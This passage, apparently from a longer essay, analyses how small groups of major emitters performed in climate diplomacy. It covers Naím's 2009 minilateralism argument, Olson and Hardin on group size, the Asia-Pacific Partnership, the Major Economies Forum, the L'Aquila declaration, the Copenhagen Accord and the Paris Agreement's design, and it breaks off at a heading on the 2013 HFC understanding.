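# Small groups of major emitters in climate diplomacy, 2009–2026, and what their record suggests for AI coalitions

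## The 2009 argument for negotiating in the smallest effective group

Minilateralism means negotiating on a shared problem among the few countries with the most influence over it, instead of among all the countries it affects. In climate diplomacy, those few are the major emitters, the economies that produce most of the world's greenhouse gases. Since the mid-2000s, alongside the much larger United Nations talks, their governments have met in the Major Economies Forum, a group of 17 economies that the United States convenes, in the G20, and in direct talks between the United States and China. The record of those meetings is relevant to a newer proposal that the few states able to build the most advanced artificial intelligence should agree on rules for it among themselves.

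In June 2009, the journalist Moisés Naím published *Minilateralism*, an essay in the magazine Foreign Policy that gave the idea the form in which climate researchers have mostly discussed it since. Governments hoped to conclude a new climate treaty at a UN conference in Copenhagen six months later, but the negotiations were going badly.

### The UN talks in 2009

Nearly every country belongs to the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty under which governments negotiate on climate. Its parties meet at an annual conference, the COP, and decide by consensus, so any determined government can hold up the rest. *A Seat at the Table*, a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, quotes a Financial Times account of how this worked at Copenhagen, where hundreds of negotiators sat in dozens of groups over highly detailed drafts. Smaller developing countries raised points of procedure, and Tuvalu and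 several other island states forced a half-day suspension by demanding that the talks aim to limit warming to 1.5°C rather than 2°C. The newspaper counted this as delay, but the lower limit was Tuvalu's central concern in the talks because the country lies only a few metres above the sea.

The convention set no binding emission targets. In 1997 the parties added the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets only for industrialised countries, on the principle that those countries should carry more of the burden. American politicians objected to leaving out China, India and other large developing economies. Stern and Antholis (2007), in *A Changing Climate*, recall that the US Senate was already on record against the protocol, by 95–0, when negotiators finished it. The United States never ratified it.

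The Kyoto Protocol's first set of targets was due to expire in 2012, and in the autumn of 2009 a successor looked unlikely. Many members of the U.S. Congress wanted absolute, near-term caps on emissions from China and India, and neither country showed any sign of accepting them. Negotiating in a small group of major emitters would not have avoided this dispute, because any such group would have included all three countries.

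### Naím's essay

Naím concluded that trying to get nearly 200 countries to agree was a "fool's errand", citing the record of earlier agreements. Governments had last reached a worldwide trade agreement in 1994, when 123 of them agreed to create the World Trade Organization. Their last significant accord on nuclear proliferation came in 1995, when 185 countries extended an existing treaty, but nuclear weapons had still spread. The United States was not among the 184 countries that had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and many of those countries missed their targets. The most recent large initiative to win wide support was the Millennium Declaration of 2000, in which 192 nations set goals on poverty and disease for 2015, but rich countries had not fully funded it.

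Naím's dates support a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. The large group did reach agreement on Kyoto and the Millennium Declaration. The failures came afterwards, when the United States stayed out of Kyoto and rich governments underfunded the Millennium Declaration. Most of those governments would also sit in a smaller group. Naím did not compare his list with the record of small groups over the same years.

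He proposed inviting "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact" on a given problem. He called this the magic number and gave five examples.

| Problem | Magic number | What Naím counted |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | 20 (the G20) | 85% of the world economy |
| Climate change | about 20 | 75% of greenhouse gas emissions |
| Nuclear proliferation | 21 | recognised and de facto nuclear states, plus several other powers that care about the problem |
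| African poverty | about 12 | the major donors and the neediest sub-Saharan countries |
| HIV/AIDS | 19 | nearly two thirds of AIDS-related deaths |

The right-hand column measures different things. For climate, Naím counted the countries that cause the damage, for AIDS the countries that suffer it, and for African poverty a mixture of payers and recipients. The definition also does not yield a number by itself. Each further country adds some effect, so "smallest" and "largest" conflict until somebody decides how much coverage, meaning the share of the problem that the members account for, is enough. Naím picked 75% for climate (emission shares have moved since) and did not explain why 60% would be too little or 90% too much. By 2013, in *The G20 is a Sad Sign of Our Uncooperative World*, his example had shrunk to the 10 largest polluters. Lim (2025), in a presentation on kinds of minilateral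 groups, still lists as open questions how small the share of countries should be and how large their share of influence. In everyday usage, "minilateralism" mostly no longer implies either threshold. The World Economic Forum's *What is 'minilateralism' and why is it on the rise?* (2026) applies the word to small groups of countries or organisations that put shared interests ahead of shared values.

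The 2009 essay also claims that small deals can grow. The founders agree among themselves, then admit any country willing to follow the rules they have written. This appeals to founders for a reason Naím did not mention, which is that their original purpose is more likely to survive as membership grows. Patrick's *The New “New Multilateralism”* (2015) describes how the United States and a handful of like-minded countries did this with the Proliferation Security Initiative, which they launched in 2003 to intercept trade in weapons of mass destruction and opened to any country that endorsed their norms.

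Naím's other claim answers the objection that small groups exclude countries. He expected uninvited countries to call the method undemocratic, but he wrote that the small group would break the gridlock and lay a foundation for more inclusive deals, and that its defects "pale in comparison" with the stalemate. This argument depends on the small group reaching agreements, because if it deadlocks too, the excluded countries have lost their say and gained nothing.

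### Older arguments about group size

The essay's reasoning goes back to the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson was writing about public goods, which are benefits that nobody can be excluded from. A stable climate is one, because a country enjoys it whether or not it helped pay for it. This invites free-riding, or benefiting from others' efforts without contributing. Each contributor bears the full cost of its contribution but receives only part of the benefit, and Olson held that the larger the group, the further it would fall short of providing the best amount of the good. He made an exception for what he called privileged groups, in which at least one member gains so much that it would provide the good even if it had to pay the whole cost itself.

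The political scientist Russell Hardin replied in *Collective Action* (1982) that Olson had confused a group's size with something that only tends to accompany it. The factor that matters is what Hardin called *k*, the size of the smallest set of members who would come out ahead by providing the good themselves while everyone else did nothing. Suppose a good has a fixed total cost *C* and is worth *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on to the members, in descending order. Then *k* is the smallest number for which *b*₁ + … + *b*ₖ ≥ *C*. In a privileged group *k* is 1. A group of 200 may have a *k* of 3, while a group of 10 may have no such subset. When one member's benefit takes nothing from another's, as with the climate, adding members does no harm and may bring in a few who value the good enough to help provide it.

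Hardin's test for a small climate group is stricter than Naím's, which was based on how much countries emit. The top 20 emitters form a "k-group" only if they would gain more from their own cuts than the cuts would cost them, even with the rest of the world contributing nothing. A group that accounts for three quarters of emissions can still fail that test.

According to Patrick, the political scientist Miles Kahler coined "minilateralism" and Naím popularised it. In *Multilateralism with small and large numbers*, Kahler (1992) drew on Olson, Hardin and the later debate to ask how governance by the many had worked since 1945. He used the new word for a system in which the great powers govern by working together, so membership depended on power. Naím instead chose members according to the problem, so one of his groups included the African countries most in need. Kahler's references included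 work on global warming, such as "The Policy Gridlock on Global Warming", published in Foreign Policy in 1990, two years before the UN convention existed.

### What a small group is for

By 2015 there were enough proposals for small climate groups that Robert Falkner, of the London School of Economics, could sort them by purpose. In *A minilateral solution for global climate change?* (2015), he distinguished easier bargaining, club benefits and legitimacy, which the proposals' advocates often conflated.

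The bargaining case is the closest to Naím's. With fewer countries, negotiators have fewer interests to reconcile and fewer side-deals to strike, and they have less reason to posture in private. The group might negotiate in full, or only hold talks and leave formal agreement to the UN. Its members can also trade concessions across subjects. In an example from a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, the United States would help India obtain nuclear technology in return for deeper cuts in the carbon intensity of India's economy, a trade that fits awkwardly into a UN text. The political scientist David Victor built a proposal on such trades. As E-International Relations describes it, each member would offer policies suited to its own circumstances and make further offers conditional on what the others did.

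A club benefit is an advantage, such as market access, that a group can give its members and withhold from everyone else. Club benefits are meant to change what countries want, which easier bargaining does not do. The model is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a post-war trade pact that began with 23 countries and grew, through its successor the World Trade Organization, to 161 members by April 2015. Outsiders joined for the lower tariffs and a way to settle disputes. No group can withhold a stable climate, so a climate club has to offer something else. Falkner lists cheap finance for low-carbon investment, technology at below-market prices and shared emissions trading. A club may also penalise members who break the rules, or put tariffs on the exports of countries that stay out.

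Legitimacy here means outsiders' acceptance that a group has the right to make its decisions. Falkner distinguishes legitimacy earned through fair and inclusive procedure from legitimacy earned through results. The UN talks were strong on procedure but produced too few results to keep the great powers interested. The proposed solution was to give those powers a recognised role with special responsibilities, and to tie that role to the convention. The political theorist Robyn Eckersley developed the fullest version, a Climate Council of "the most capable, the most responsible and the most vulnerable" countries, which would settle a deal and then take it to all the parties for approval.

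These purposes call for different members, and the proposed groups varied widely in size. Naím wanted about 20 countries. Victor suggested between 12 and 20 and at one point favoured the 17-member Major Economies Forum, which Brookings' *Beyond the Climate Impasse* also argued for. Anthony Brenton identified eight "climate great powers", the sociologist Anthony Giddens proposed six members, William Antholis and Strobe Talbott proposed four, and several researchers considered the United States and China alone. Eckersley's council could have had from 8 to 23 members, because it needed room for countries that emit little and stand to lose a great deal. A club of willing countries has no set size, but it covers a smaller share of emissions if it leaves out a reluctant major emitter.

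Even when a group has a single purpose, its membership can be disputed. Stern and Antholis (2007), in *Climate Change*, proposed an "E8" of national leaders in a memorandum to the next American president. Todd Stern became chief US climate negotiator in 2009. The Center for American Progress lists the members as the United States, the European Union, Japan, Russia, China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Falkner ranked countries by emissions, economic output and population. Five of the eight members are in the top ten on all three measures, and Japan and Brazil are on two. South Africa is not in the top ten on any measure, while Canada, which is not in the E8, is in the top ten on two.

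### The first objections

Other writers at Foreign Policy answered Naím within days, and *Debating "Minilateralism"*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, summarises their replies. Daniel Drezner agreed with reservations, because existing global bodies lend legitimacy that a small group lacks. Stephen Walt doubted that small groups could do much where the great powers disagreed. Ian Bremmer argued that no institution could handle the biggest problems without China, India, Russia and Brazil, yet some of these newer powers disagreed with the established ones on very big questions and cared more about politics at home. His is the most damaging of the early criticisms, because he accepts Naím's method and finds the problem among the countries it selects. World Politics Review's *Multilateral Paralysis* made the same point about the G20, whose authority faded once the financial crisis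 was less urgent.

Another complaint was that "minilateralism" might become a polite name for the kind of coalition that invaded Iraq. David Rothkopf replied that such a coalition was really disguised unilateralism and that Naím meant a "coalition of the influential". The Opinio Juris post objected that nobody had said how much influence was enough or who would judge. It raised two more problems: a small deal might conflict with the law of a wider treaty, and small trade groups might become rival blocs instead of growing into a global agreement. Naím's open door only partly answers the second problem, because it lets outsiders join but doesn't stop them from forming their own bloc.

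Defenders of the UN talks had a more practical reply, according to the Council on Foreign Relations commentary. They said the big countries already meet separately to settle final outcomes, so they can bargain in a small group without leaving the convention. This weakens the argument that a small group is faster, but it does less to weaken the argument that a small group can tailor trades to its members, which is hard to do well in a common UN text.

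The hardest objection to answer was still that small groups exclude countries. Carnegie Council's *Is Multilateralism Dead?* (2013) gives the example of the Maldives, which minilateralists would leave out of the negotiations because it has little geopolitical weight, and reports their reply that an undemocratic climate deal is better than none. Naím conceded the same year that excluded countries "surely have a point", but held that this was a better problem to have than the consequences of inaction. Winkler and Beaumont (2010) rejected that trade-off in *Fair and effective multilateralism*, arguing that the UN convention was the only legitimate and fully inclusive forum, and that only a binding agreement could assure each government that the others would act. Stavins (2010), in *The Path Forward for Climate Talks*, drew nearly the opposite lesson from Copenhagen, where he thought the convention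 had lost credibility as the main place to negotiate. Naím's argument depended on small groups achieving more than large ones, and six years after his essay Patrick could find little concrete evidence that they did.

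## First tests, 2005–2009: the Asia-Pacific Partnership, L'Aquila and Copenhagen

When Naím published his essay in June 2009, a small group of major emitters had already been meeting on climate for more than three years. The Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate had six founding members: Australia, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Together they produced 48% of the world's greenhouse gases, according to Down To Earth's *Asia-Pacific Partnership holds its first meeting* (2006). The group did well by Naím's standard because it had so few members for that share of emissions, and because they included the United States, China and India, whose quarrel over targets was holding up the UN talks.

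### The Asia-Pacific Partnership

Ministers announced the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate without warning in July 2005, at a regional meeting in Laos. McGee (2011), in *Exclusive Minilateralism*, counts the United States and Australia as its main promoters. Both had accepted emission targets at Kyoto in 1997 but then declined to ratify the protocol. The founders nevertheless wrote in the partnership's *Charter* (2006) that they meant it to complement the Kyoto Protocol, not replace it. Falkner describes the partnership as the Bush administration's alternative to Kyoto.

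The Partnership's charter could hardly conflict with Kyoto, because it was not legally binding. Each partner decided how to take part and whether to contribute money or staff, normally paid the costs it incurred, and could leave on 90 days' notice. A governing committee made decisions by consensus, as the UN conference does, but with six members instead of nearly 200. The partners set no emission targets and talked instead about lowering greenhouse gas intensity, meaning emissions per unit of economic output. In a growing economy, intensity can fall for years while total emissions rise.

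Eight task forces of officials and company representatives did the practical work of the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate. Five dealt with sectors that use a lot of energy (aluminium, buildings and appliances, cement, coal mining, and steel) and three with energy supply (cleaner fossil fuels, renewables, and power generation and transmission). A 2009 partnership fact sheet lists typical projects, such as burning waste as fuel in cement kilns, standardising energy-efficient lighting, managing the residue from aluminium production and developing health and safety strategies for coal mines. Several of these would have been worth doing even without climate change, and the coal-mine project has no obvious effect on emissions.

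By 2009 the committee had approved more than 170 projects. According to McGee, member governments had pledged only US$200 million of public money by 2008, which comes to a little over $1 million per project. They expected companies to pay for much of the rest. Fujiwara (2012), in *Sector-specific Activities as the Driving Force towards a Low-Carbon Economy*, draws on a study for the European Commission in which most participants valued the contacts and the exchange of information. The study also found that a shortage of money and weak capacity to collect data were barriers.

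The partnership did not grow as Naím later expected small groups to. New Zealand, Russia and Mexico showed interest and would have had almost no rules to follow, but the partners admitted only Canada, in October 2007.

The partnership closed in April 2011, and its power, cement and steel task forces moved to another programme. Falkner finds that it had little discernible effect on emission trends. He reports that observers widely saw it as a "laggards' club" because three of its key members, the United States, Australia and Canada, had governments that doubted the need for urgent action. He concludes that a small forum makes little difference unless ambitious and powerful countries lead it.

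The partnership is only moderate evidence for that conclusion. Its members never set up comprehensive monitoring and verification, so a small effect on emissions would have been hard to detect. Australia ratified the Kyoto Protocol in late 2007 under a new government, and Barack Obama became president of the United States in January 2009. Neither government turned the partnership into a place for negotiating emission cuts, which suggests that its voluntary design mattered as well as its leaders' attitudes. But by then the United States had another small group for that purpose.

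### From the Major Economies Meetings to the Major Economies Forum

President George W. Bush had started that group in 2007, when he invited 15 of the largest economies and emitters to what became known as the Major Economies Meetings. He wanted them to agree on a long-term goal for cutting world emissions, while each country chose its own medium-term targets and programmes.

Australia tried something similar that September, when it hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Sydney and asked the 21 member economies to support a non-binding long-term goal for world emissions. China was reluctant to discuss such a goal, and the leaders promised only to work towards a common understanding on one. They also agreed to reduce energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output, by 25% between 2005 and 2030. This target applied to the region as a whole, so no single government was answerable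 for it.

Bush's meetings had a similar result. At the last of them, in Hokkaido, Japan, in July 2008, the leaders endorsed a "shared vision" of a long-term goal without putting a number on it. Developed countries undertook to make absolute cuts in the medium term, but "where applicable" they could first stop their emissions from growing. McGee points out that this exception accommodated Bush's policy of concentrating on stopping the growth of US emissions, with no absolute cut until at least 2025.

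Obama relaunched the meetings in March 2009 as the Major Economies Forum on Energy and Climate, which had 17 members and met five times before Copenhagen. Its format was close to that of Bush's meetings. Governments met without environmental groups, researchers or business lobbies, and both administrations presented the talks as support for the UN negotiations.

The American position had changed more than the format had. In the White House's *Remarks by the President on Major Economies Forum Declaration* (2009), Obama conceded that the United States had sometimes failed to meet its responsibilities. He also cited a bill that would cut the country's carbon pollution by more than 80% by 2050, although only the House of Representatives had passed it.

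At a preparatory session in Paris in May, officials discussed a peak year for emissions, medium-term targets and an ambitious 2050 goal for developed countries, according to the chairs' summary in the Bureau of Oceans and International Environmental and Scientific Affairs' *Second Preparatory Meeting of the Major Economies Forum on Energy and Climate* (2009). These were most of the numbers that a serious deal would need, and six weeks later the officials' leaders had to decide which of them to put in writing.

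### The L'Aquila declaration

The leaders met in L'Aquila, Italy, on 9 July 2009, during the summit of the G8 (seven rich democracies and Russia). They issued a text signed by Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Mexico, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. By Obama's count, the signatories were responsible for more than three quarters of the world's carbon pollution. The group nearly fitted the description in Naím's essay, published weeks earlier.

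In the declaration of the Major Economies Forum (2009), the leaders "recognize the scientific view" that the world should not warm by more than 2°C above pre-industrial levels. Developing countries had not acknowledged this limit before, as Obama stressed to reporters. But the leaders recognized it only as the view of scientists, and did not adopt it as their own target or work out what it would require of anyone.

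The commitments on emissions contained no figures. Developed countries promised "robust" reductions in the medium term. Developing countries promised a "meaningful deviation from business as usual", which meant lower emissions than they would otherwise have had, but possibly higher than in 2009. World emissions were to peak "as soon as possible", with more time for developing countries. The leaders promised only to identify, before Copenhagen, a goal for "substantially reducing" world emissions by 2050. The only aim with a figure was to double public investment in low-carbon technology research by 2015.

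Obama told reporters at the press conference that the leaders had agreed to establish a peak year at the earliest possible date, but the declaration contains no promise to name a year.

The lack of 2050 targets stood out because the G8 had agreed the day before to work towards halving world emissions by that year, with developed countries cutting theirs by 80%. All eight members then signed the forum's declaration, which left out both figures. Agence Europe's *EU speaks of beneficial but insufficient breakthrough by Major Economies Forum* (2009) explains that the emerging economies considered the world goal unrealistic unless the most industrialised countries, which produced 40% of emissions, had targets for 2020.

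By a rough calculation, halving world emissions from their 2009 level by 2050 would have required developing countries to emit 30% less than in 2009, even if industrialised countries cut their own emissions by 80%. Industrialised countries produced 40% of the 2009 total, so after that cut they would still have emitted 8% of it. That would have left 42% for developing countries, which were then emitting 60% and expected to have larger populations and, they hoped, much larger economies by 2050. Accepting the world goal would in effect have meant accepting this share of the work, before the rich countries had committed themselves to anything for the next decade.

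European leaders welcomed the language on 2°C as a breakthrough. Danish Prime Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen, who would host the Copenhagen conference, said he was encouraged but that it was not enough. The forum kept meeting that year but never agreed on a figure for medium-term cuts.

### The last days of Copenhagen

When the conference opened on 7 December, delegates had a nearly 200-page draft on long-term cooperation, with thousands of brackets around disputed passages. It was the most complex document in the history of the UN climate convention, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009).

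The Danish government had prepared its own text and shown it to selected countries. The Guardian obtained a version and published it on the second day, and the main bloc of developing countries, the G77 and China, denounced it as undemocratic. On 16 December Denmark announced that it would introduce two compromise texts anyway. So many delegations objected that the conference lost a full day of negotiations.

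The following night the EU, Japan, Canada, the Marshall Islands and others asked for a small group to settle the political questions. The G77 and China replied that any such group would have to be open-ended and let the negotiating blocs choose their own representatives. By 3 a.m. on Friday 18 December, most of the groups drafting the official text had made little progress.

Denmark had convened 26 leaders, who were already negotiating elsewhere in the building, but it had not confirmed the meeting to other delegates. *Copenhagen ends by only “noting” an Accord after much wrangling* (Khor, 2009) lists the United States, China, India, Russia, Japan and the large European countries among the participants, along with Ethiopia, Grenada and Saudi Arabia. Khor headed the South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries, and was strongly critical of the process. The Maldives and Lesotho also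 took part. The group included major emitters, vulnerable countries and spokesmen for regional blocs, so it looked more like Eckersley's proposed Climate Council than Naím's top 20 emitters.

The 26 worked through Thursday night without agreeing. On Friday, with the talks close to collapse, Obama walked into a room where the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa were meeting. The five leaders settled the wording of the most contentious passages, especially on how far outsiders could check developing countries' emission cuts. World Nuclear News' *Copenhagen ends in disappointment* (2009) observed that none of the five countries had a reduction target under the Kyoto Protocol and that no European leader was in the drafting group.

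They took their text, the Copenhagen Accord, back to the larger group. Obama then announced a deal to the American press and flew home. Many delegates first learned of the Accord from the internet, and a developing-country official told Khor that even some of the 26 leaders had not seen the final draft.

A comparison with the L'Aquila declaration shows which subjects had moved in five months.

| Subject | L'Aquila declaration, July 2009 | Copenhagen Accord, December 2009 |
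|---|---|---|
| Warming | Scientific view that it ought not to exceed 2°C | Deep emission cuts to keep it below 2°C; a review by 2015 to consider 1.5°C |
| World emissions in 2050 | A goal to be identified before Copenhagen | No goal |
| Peak in world emissions | As soon as possible | As soon as possible |
| Developed countries | "Robust" medium-term reductions | Targets for 2020, which each country would submit by 31 January 2010 |
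| Developing countries | Emissions below business as usual | Actions, which each country would submit by the same date; voluntary for the poorest countries and small islands |
| Checking | "Applicable" measurement, reporting and verification | Domestic checks, reports every two years and "international consultations and analysis"; international checks on actions that receive foreign support |
| Finance for developing countries | More money, no figure | Close to $30 billion over 2010–2012; a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020 |

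The leaders had made progress on funding and verification. They also provided for a Green Climate Fund, a technology mechanism, a mechanism to reduce deforestation and a panel to study sources of finance. But they had made almost no progress on the size of emission cuts. Two appendices to the Accord, one for developed countries' targets and one for developing countries' actions, were blank tables.

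### Why the conference only took note

The closing session began at 3 a.m. on Saturday 19 December. Rasmussen, who was presiding, introduced the Accord as the work of a "representative group of leaders", gave delegations an hour to read it and tried to suspend the meeting. Claudia Salerno of Venezuela banged her country's nameplate on the table, hard enough to cut her hand, until he stopped.

Some of the objections were about procedure. Venezuela complained that only 25 of 192 countries had taken part and that nobody had given Denmark a mandate to convene them. Bolivia was offended at being given 60 minutes to decide on the lives of millions, and denied that leaders could represent countries they had not consulted. Nicaragua and Cuba also rejected the process.

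Other objections were to the Accord's contents, and some came from countries that expected to suffer most from warming. Tuvalu told the meeting that the Accord lacked a scientific basis, an international insurance mechanism and any guarantee that the Kyoto Protocol would continue. Its delegate compared the money on offer to thirty pieces of silver. Sudan's delegate argued that 2°C of warming worldwide would mean far more in Africa, then compared the Accord to the values behind the Holocaust. Several governments asked him to withdraw the comparison. Cuba wanted developed countries to cut their emissions by at least 45% by 2020.

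Most countries that spoke wanted to adopt the Accord, including the EU, Japan and Russia, as well as Ethiopia for the African Union, Lesotho for the least developed countries and Grenada for the small island states. Mohamed Nasheed, the president of the Maldives, appealed to delegates to keep the document alive, although he too wanted a limit of 1.5°C. All four of these developing countries had been in the group of 26. Denmark's decision to invite them won the Accord support that the five drafters could not have provided themselves. But these countries could not commit every member of the blocs they spoke for. Tuvalu, one of the small island states, and Sudan, a member of the African Union, opposed the Accord.

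Khor noticed that China and India, two of the Accord's drafters, did not urge anyone to adopt it. Later that day China questioned the legal significance of associating with a text that a "very small group" had negotiated, although its own premier had been in that group.

A few objectors could stop the Accord because the parties to the convention had never agreed on a voting rule and therefore decided by consensus. On the first day of the conference, Papua New Guinea had proposed decisions by a two-thirds majority, but there was no consensus for that either. In the closing session, the United Kingdom and Slovenia suggested adopting the Accord and recording the names of the countries that opposed it. Saudi Arabia, which had been one of the 26 and supported the text, replied that the rules did not allow this. Rasmussen eventually agreed with Saudi Arabia and suspended the session at 8:03 a.m.

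The UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, joined talks on the conference floor, after which Philip Weech of the Bahamas proposed at 10:35 that the conference "takes note" of the Accord. The parties accepted. In UN usage, Khor explains, taking note of a document means neither approving nor rejecting it, so the decision did not oblige any party to carry out the Accord. Countries that supported the Accord could register their names. The United States counted "five or six" opponents among the 194 parties.

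### Rescue or evasion

Todd Stern, the chief US negotiator, defended the outcome a few weeks later. Scientific American's *Copenhagen Accord Was an "Important Step Forward," Says U.S. Climate Negotiator* reports his view that the Accord had broken through the "firewall" between developed and developing countries, because developing countries had agreed for the first time to commit to emission cuts. He expected further progress to depend on small groups like the major economies' meetings, which he valued for allowing conversations that larger settings did not. *15th Session of the Conference of the Parties*, by the American climate policy organisation C2ES, also credits the Accord with providing for the first explicit pledges by all major economies, including China, but finds no clear path to a binding treaty.

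The order of events supports Stern. Two years of formal talks had not produced a text that leaders could sign, and then a handful of leaders finished one in a day. The Accord also lasted. In Cancún a year later, the full conference formally adopted all its main elements, over Bolivia's objection.

It is less clear that the group's small size made the difference. The same five governments had met all year in the Major Economies Forum, with 12 other members, and had not agreed on the missing numbers. Nor had the group of 26. On the Friday, the five leaders were negotiating in person, with hours left and the world's press outside. They also negotiated without the Europeans, who had come to Copenhagen asking for a legally binding agreement. The Europeans' absence probably made a deal easier to reach and less demanding.

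Falkner argues that the Accord succeeded because it avoided the hardest issues, especially how to divide the burden of cutting emissions among the main emitters. The blank appendices are strong evidence for this. Developing countries had demanded that developed countries cut their emissions by more than 40% between 1990 and 2020, while the developed countries' pledges at the time added up to between 13% and 19%, by Khor's figures. Instead of narrowing that gap, the five leaders set a date by which each government would enter a number of its own choosing, which is close to what Bush had proposed in 2007. The resulting pledges were too small for the temperature limit the leaders had endorsed. McGee cites an assessment that they implied more than 3°C of warming.

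Falkner's judgement fits the emission targets better than the rest of the Accord. Verification had been one of the main obstacles before Copenhagen, and the clause on "international consultations and analysis" was reportedly a compromise between the United States and China, although nobody had yet defined the phrase. Direct talks between leaders had made progress on a real dispute between two major emitters.

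The finance figures were also substantial, and many delegates considered them the most successful part of the deal, but the small group deserves less credit for them. On the opening day Australia, speaking for a group of developed countries, had already described $10 billion a year by 2012 as an emerging consensus. The Accord did not set each donor's share, and its promise to "mobilise" $100 billion a year allowed donors to count private money.

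The Accord's finance provisions also showed how much the small group still needed the large one. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin found the basis for carrying them out uncertain because the conference had only taken note of the Accord. Ed Miliband, the British minister, told the closing session that unless countries' support for the Accord was properly registered, "we won't operationalise the funds".

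## The forum, the United States–China deals and the Paris Agreement, 2010–2016

In April 2010, four months after the Copenhagen conference, the Major Economies Forum met in Washington to review the outcome and prepare for the next COP. Participants agreed that small, informal discussions like theirs had contributed to success in Copenhagen, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development, which reports on environmental negotiations (IISD, 2010). This was a generous assessment, because the forum had met throughout 2009 without settling the size of anyone's emission cuts. For the rest of Obama's presidency, the forum had the more modest role of helping ministers and officials talk through disputes in the UN negotiations, while agreements came from the UN and, increasingly, from direct talks between the United States and China.

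### How the forum worked

The Washington meeting was the sixth for "leaders' representatives", and a meeting in Luxembourg in July 2015 was the 22nd, so the forum met about three times a year. Presidents and prime ministers had attended once, at L'Aquila. In *Todd Stern* (2019), a Georgetown University podcast interview, the former chief US negotiator described his counterparts as ministers, with exceptions such as Brazil's, who was a senior foreign ministry official. The delegates' list for April 2012 is more mixed, and includes Mexico's environment secretary, South Korea's climate ambassador, a legal adviser from Australia's climate department and an assistant to an adviser to the Russian president (Major Economies Forum, 2012). Foreign ministers first met in the forum in September 2014, at the invitation of John Kerry, the US secretary of state (IISD, 2014).

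The forum's 17 members produced about 80% of world emissions (IISD, 2014), but other countries usually attended its meetings too. Barbados, Denmark, Egypt, Singapore and Spain attended in September 2010, and seven more countries were invited but could not come. Fifteen members and nine guests, including the Maldives and the Marshall Islands, attended the April 2015 meeting (IISD, 2015). Inviting guests partly answered the complaint that small groups exclude vulnerable countries, although the guests had no right to a seat.

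Stern had preferred small groups since Kyoto in 1997 and the following year's COP, which he found too chaotic for governments to develop their positions. The forum's chairs kept its conversations discreet by writing summaries that mostly attributed views to "some" or "many" participants without naming countries.

The Major Economies Forum's *Chair's Summary* (2010) for September of that year shows how much such talks could achieve. Participants wanted the coming COP in Cancún to approve a balanced package, but disagreed about what would count as balanced. They discussed how to make the Copenhagen pledges official and how to establish international checks on developing countries' reports within the UN system. The Cancún conference dealt with both three months later. Participants were also divided on the Kyoto Protocol. Some thought it very important to continue it, others refused to accept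 a second round of targets, and a third group would accept one if a wider agreement covered the major economies on terms they liked. A year later, the protocol's future was still among the unresolved issues on the forum's agenda, according to IISD (2011).

The full UN conference provided the way out. At Durban in December 2011, the parties to the convention agreed to negotiate a new agreement by 2015 that would be "applicable to all Parties". RealClearWire's *Stern's Climate Lesson for the Trump Administration* (2024), Rupert Darwall's hostile review of Stern's memoir, treats those words as a sign that China and other defenders of the old division between developed and developing countries were losing ground. Darwall traces the change partly to small island states (most of which were never in the forum) that wanted every country to act and had begun to break with the rest of the developing-country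 bloc.

### Rehearsing the Paris design

The parties concluded the Paris Agreement in December 2015. Each country sets its own national pledge (NDC) and has no legal duty to fulfil it, but is legally required to report its emissions and progress, let experts review the report, and submit a new pledge every five years. Stern (2018), in *The future of the Paris climate regime*, calls this a bet that norms and reputation would push countries to do more over time. In his view, binding targets with penalties would have driven many countries away and led the others to promise less.

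The forum's members had discussed nearly all of this in advance. The table compares the final agreement with their discussions in July 2013, as IISD (2013) reported them, and in April and July 2015.

| Issue | Discussion in the forum | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets targets | 2013: nationally determined commitments, perhaps with limits on countries' choice of time frame and form | Each country, with few limits |
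| Legal force | 2013: different force for different provisions; 2015: some support for binding "accountability" | Binding duty to report, non-binding targets |
| Reporting | April 2015: many wanted early agreement on accounting rules, and help instead of punishment | Common duties, expert review, no penalties |
| Updates | April 2015: general support for a regular, shared timetable | New pledges every five years |
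| Outside assessment of pledges | April 2015: disagreement | A collective stocktake; nobody can reject a country's pledge |
| Long-term goal for emissions | April 2015: support, but also doubts | Net zero in the second half of the century |

The close match does not prove that the forum shaped the agreement, because governments were having the same argument in the UN talks. UNFCCC (2013) recorded that some parties opposed weak self-defined targets, while others thought nationally determined actions were most likely to be carried out. The idea of self-chosen targets was older than either discussion. President Bush had proposed them for the medium term in 2007, and Darwall reports that the British negotiator Pete Betts suggested national plans before Copenhagen. The Foreign Service Journal (2017), a magazine for American diplomats, credits Stern's team at the State Department with designing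 the "pledge and review" approach. The forum probably contributed by letting governments find out early which versions of the idea the major emitters would refuse.

At the July 2015 meeting in Luxembourg, every major emitter learned what the United States would not accept, five months before the Paris conference. IISD (2015) reports that Stern said the United States supported binding rules on reporting but opposed binding emission targets. The EU wanted a legally binding agreement that also covered emissions. The United States opposed binding targets because the Senate had to approve new treaties. The Senate had already approved the 1992 convention, so an agreement that added only procedures to it could avoid another vote. This plan nearly failed in Paris over one word. According to Harvard Law School, Stern found that the final text said developed countries "shall" cut their emissions, where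 earlier drafts had said "should", and he and Kerry spent 90 minutes getting it changed.

King's news report on the April 2015 meeting, *Lasting regime for climate action more important to global deal*, was more critical of the forum and found that it had delivered little of real substance. King's sources also told him that China, India and Saudi Arabia had doubts about a long-term goal. The goal survived because of pressure from elsewhere. Farhana Yamin, a British lawyer who worked with the Marshall Islands, had proposed net zero emissions by 2050 to Stern two years earlier, and Stern wrote in his memoir that he nearly laughed. The Marshall Islands then led the small island states in demanding both net zero and a mention of 1.5°C, and the United States sided with them in Paris. The largest emitters, meeting alone, would have had little reason to produce either.

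### The HFC understanding of June 2013

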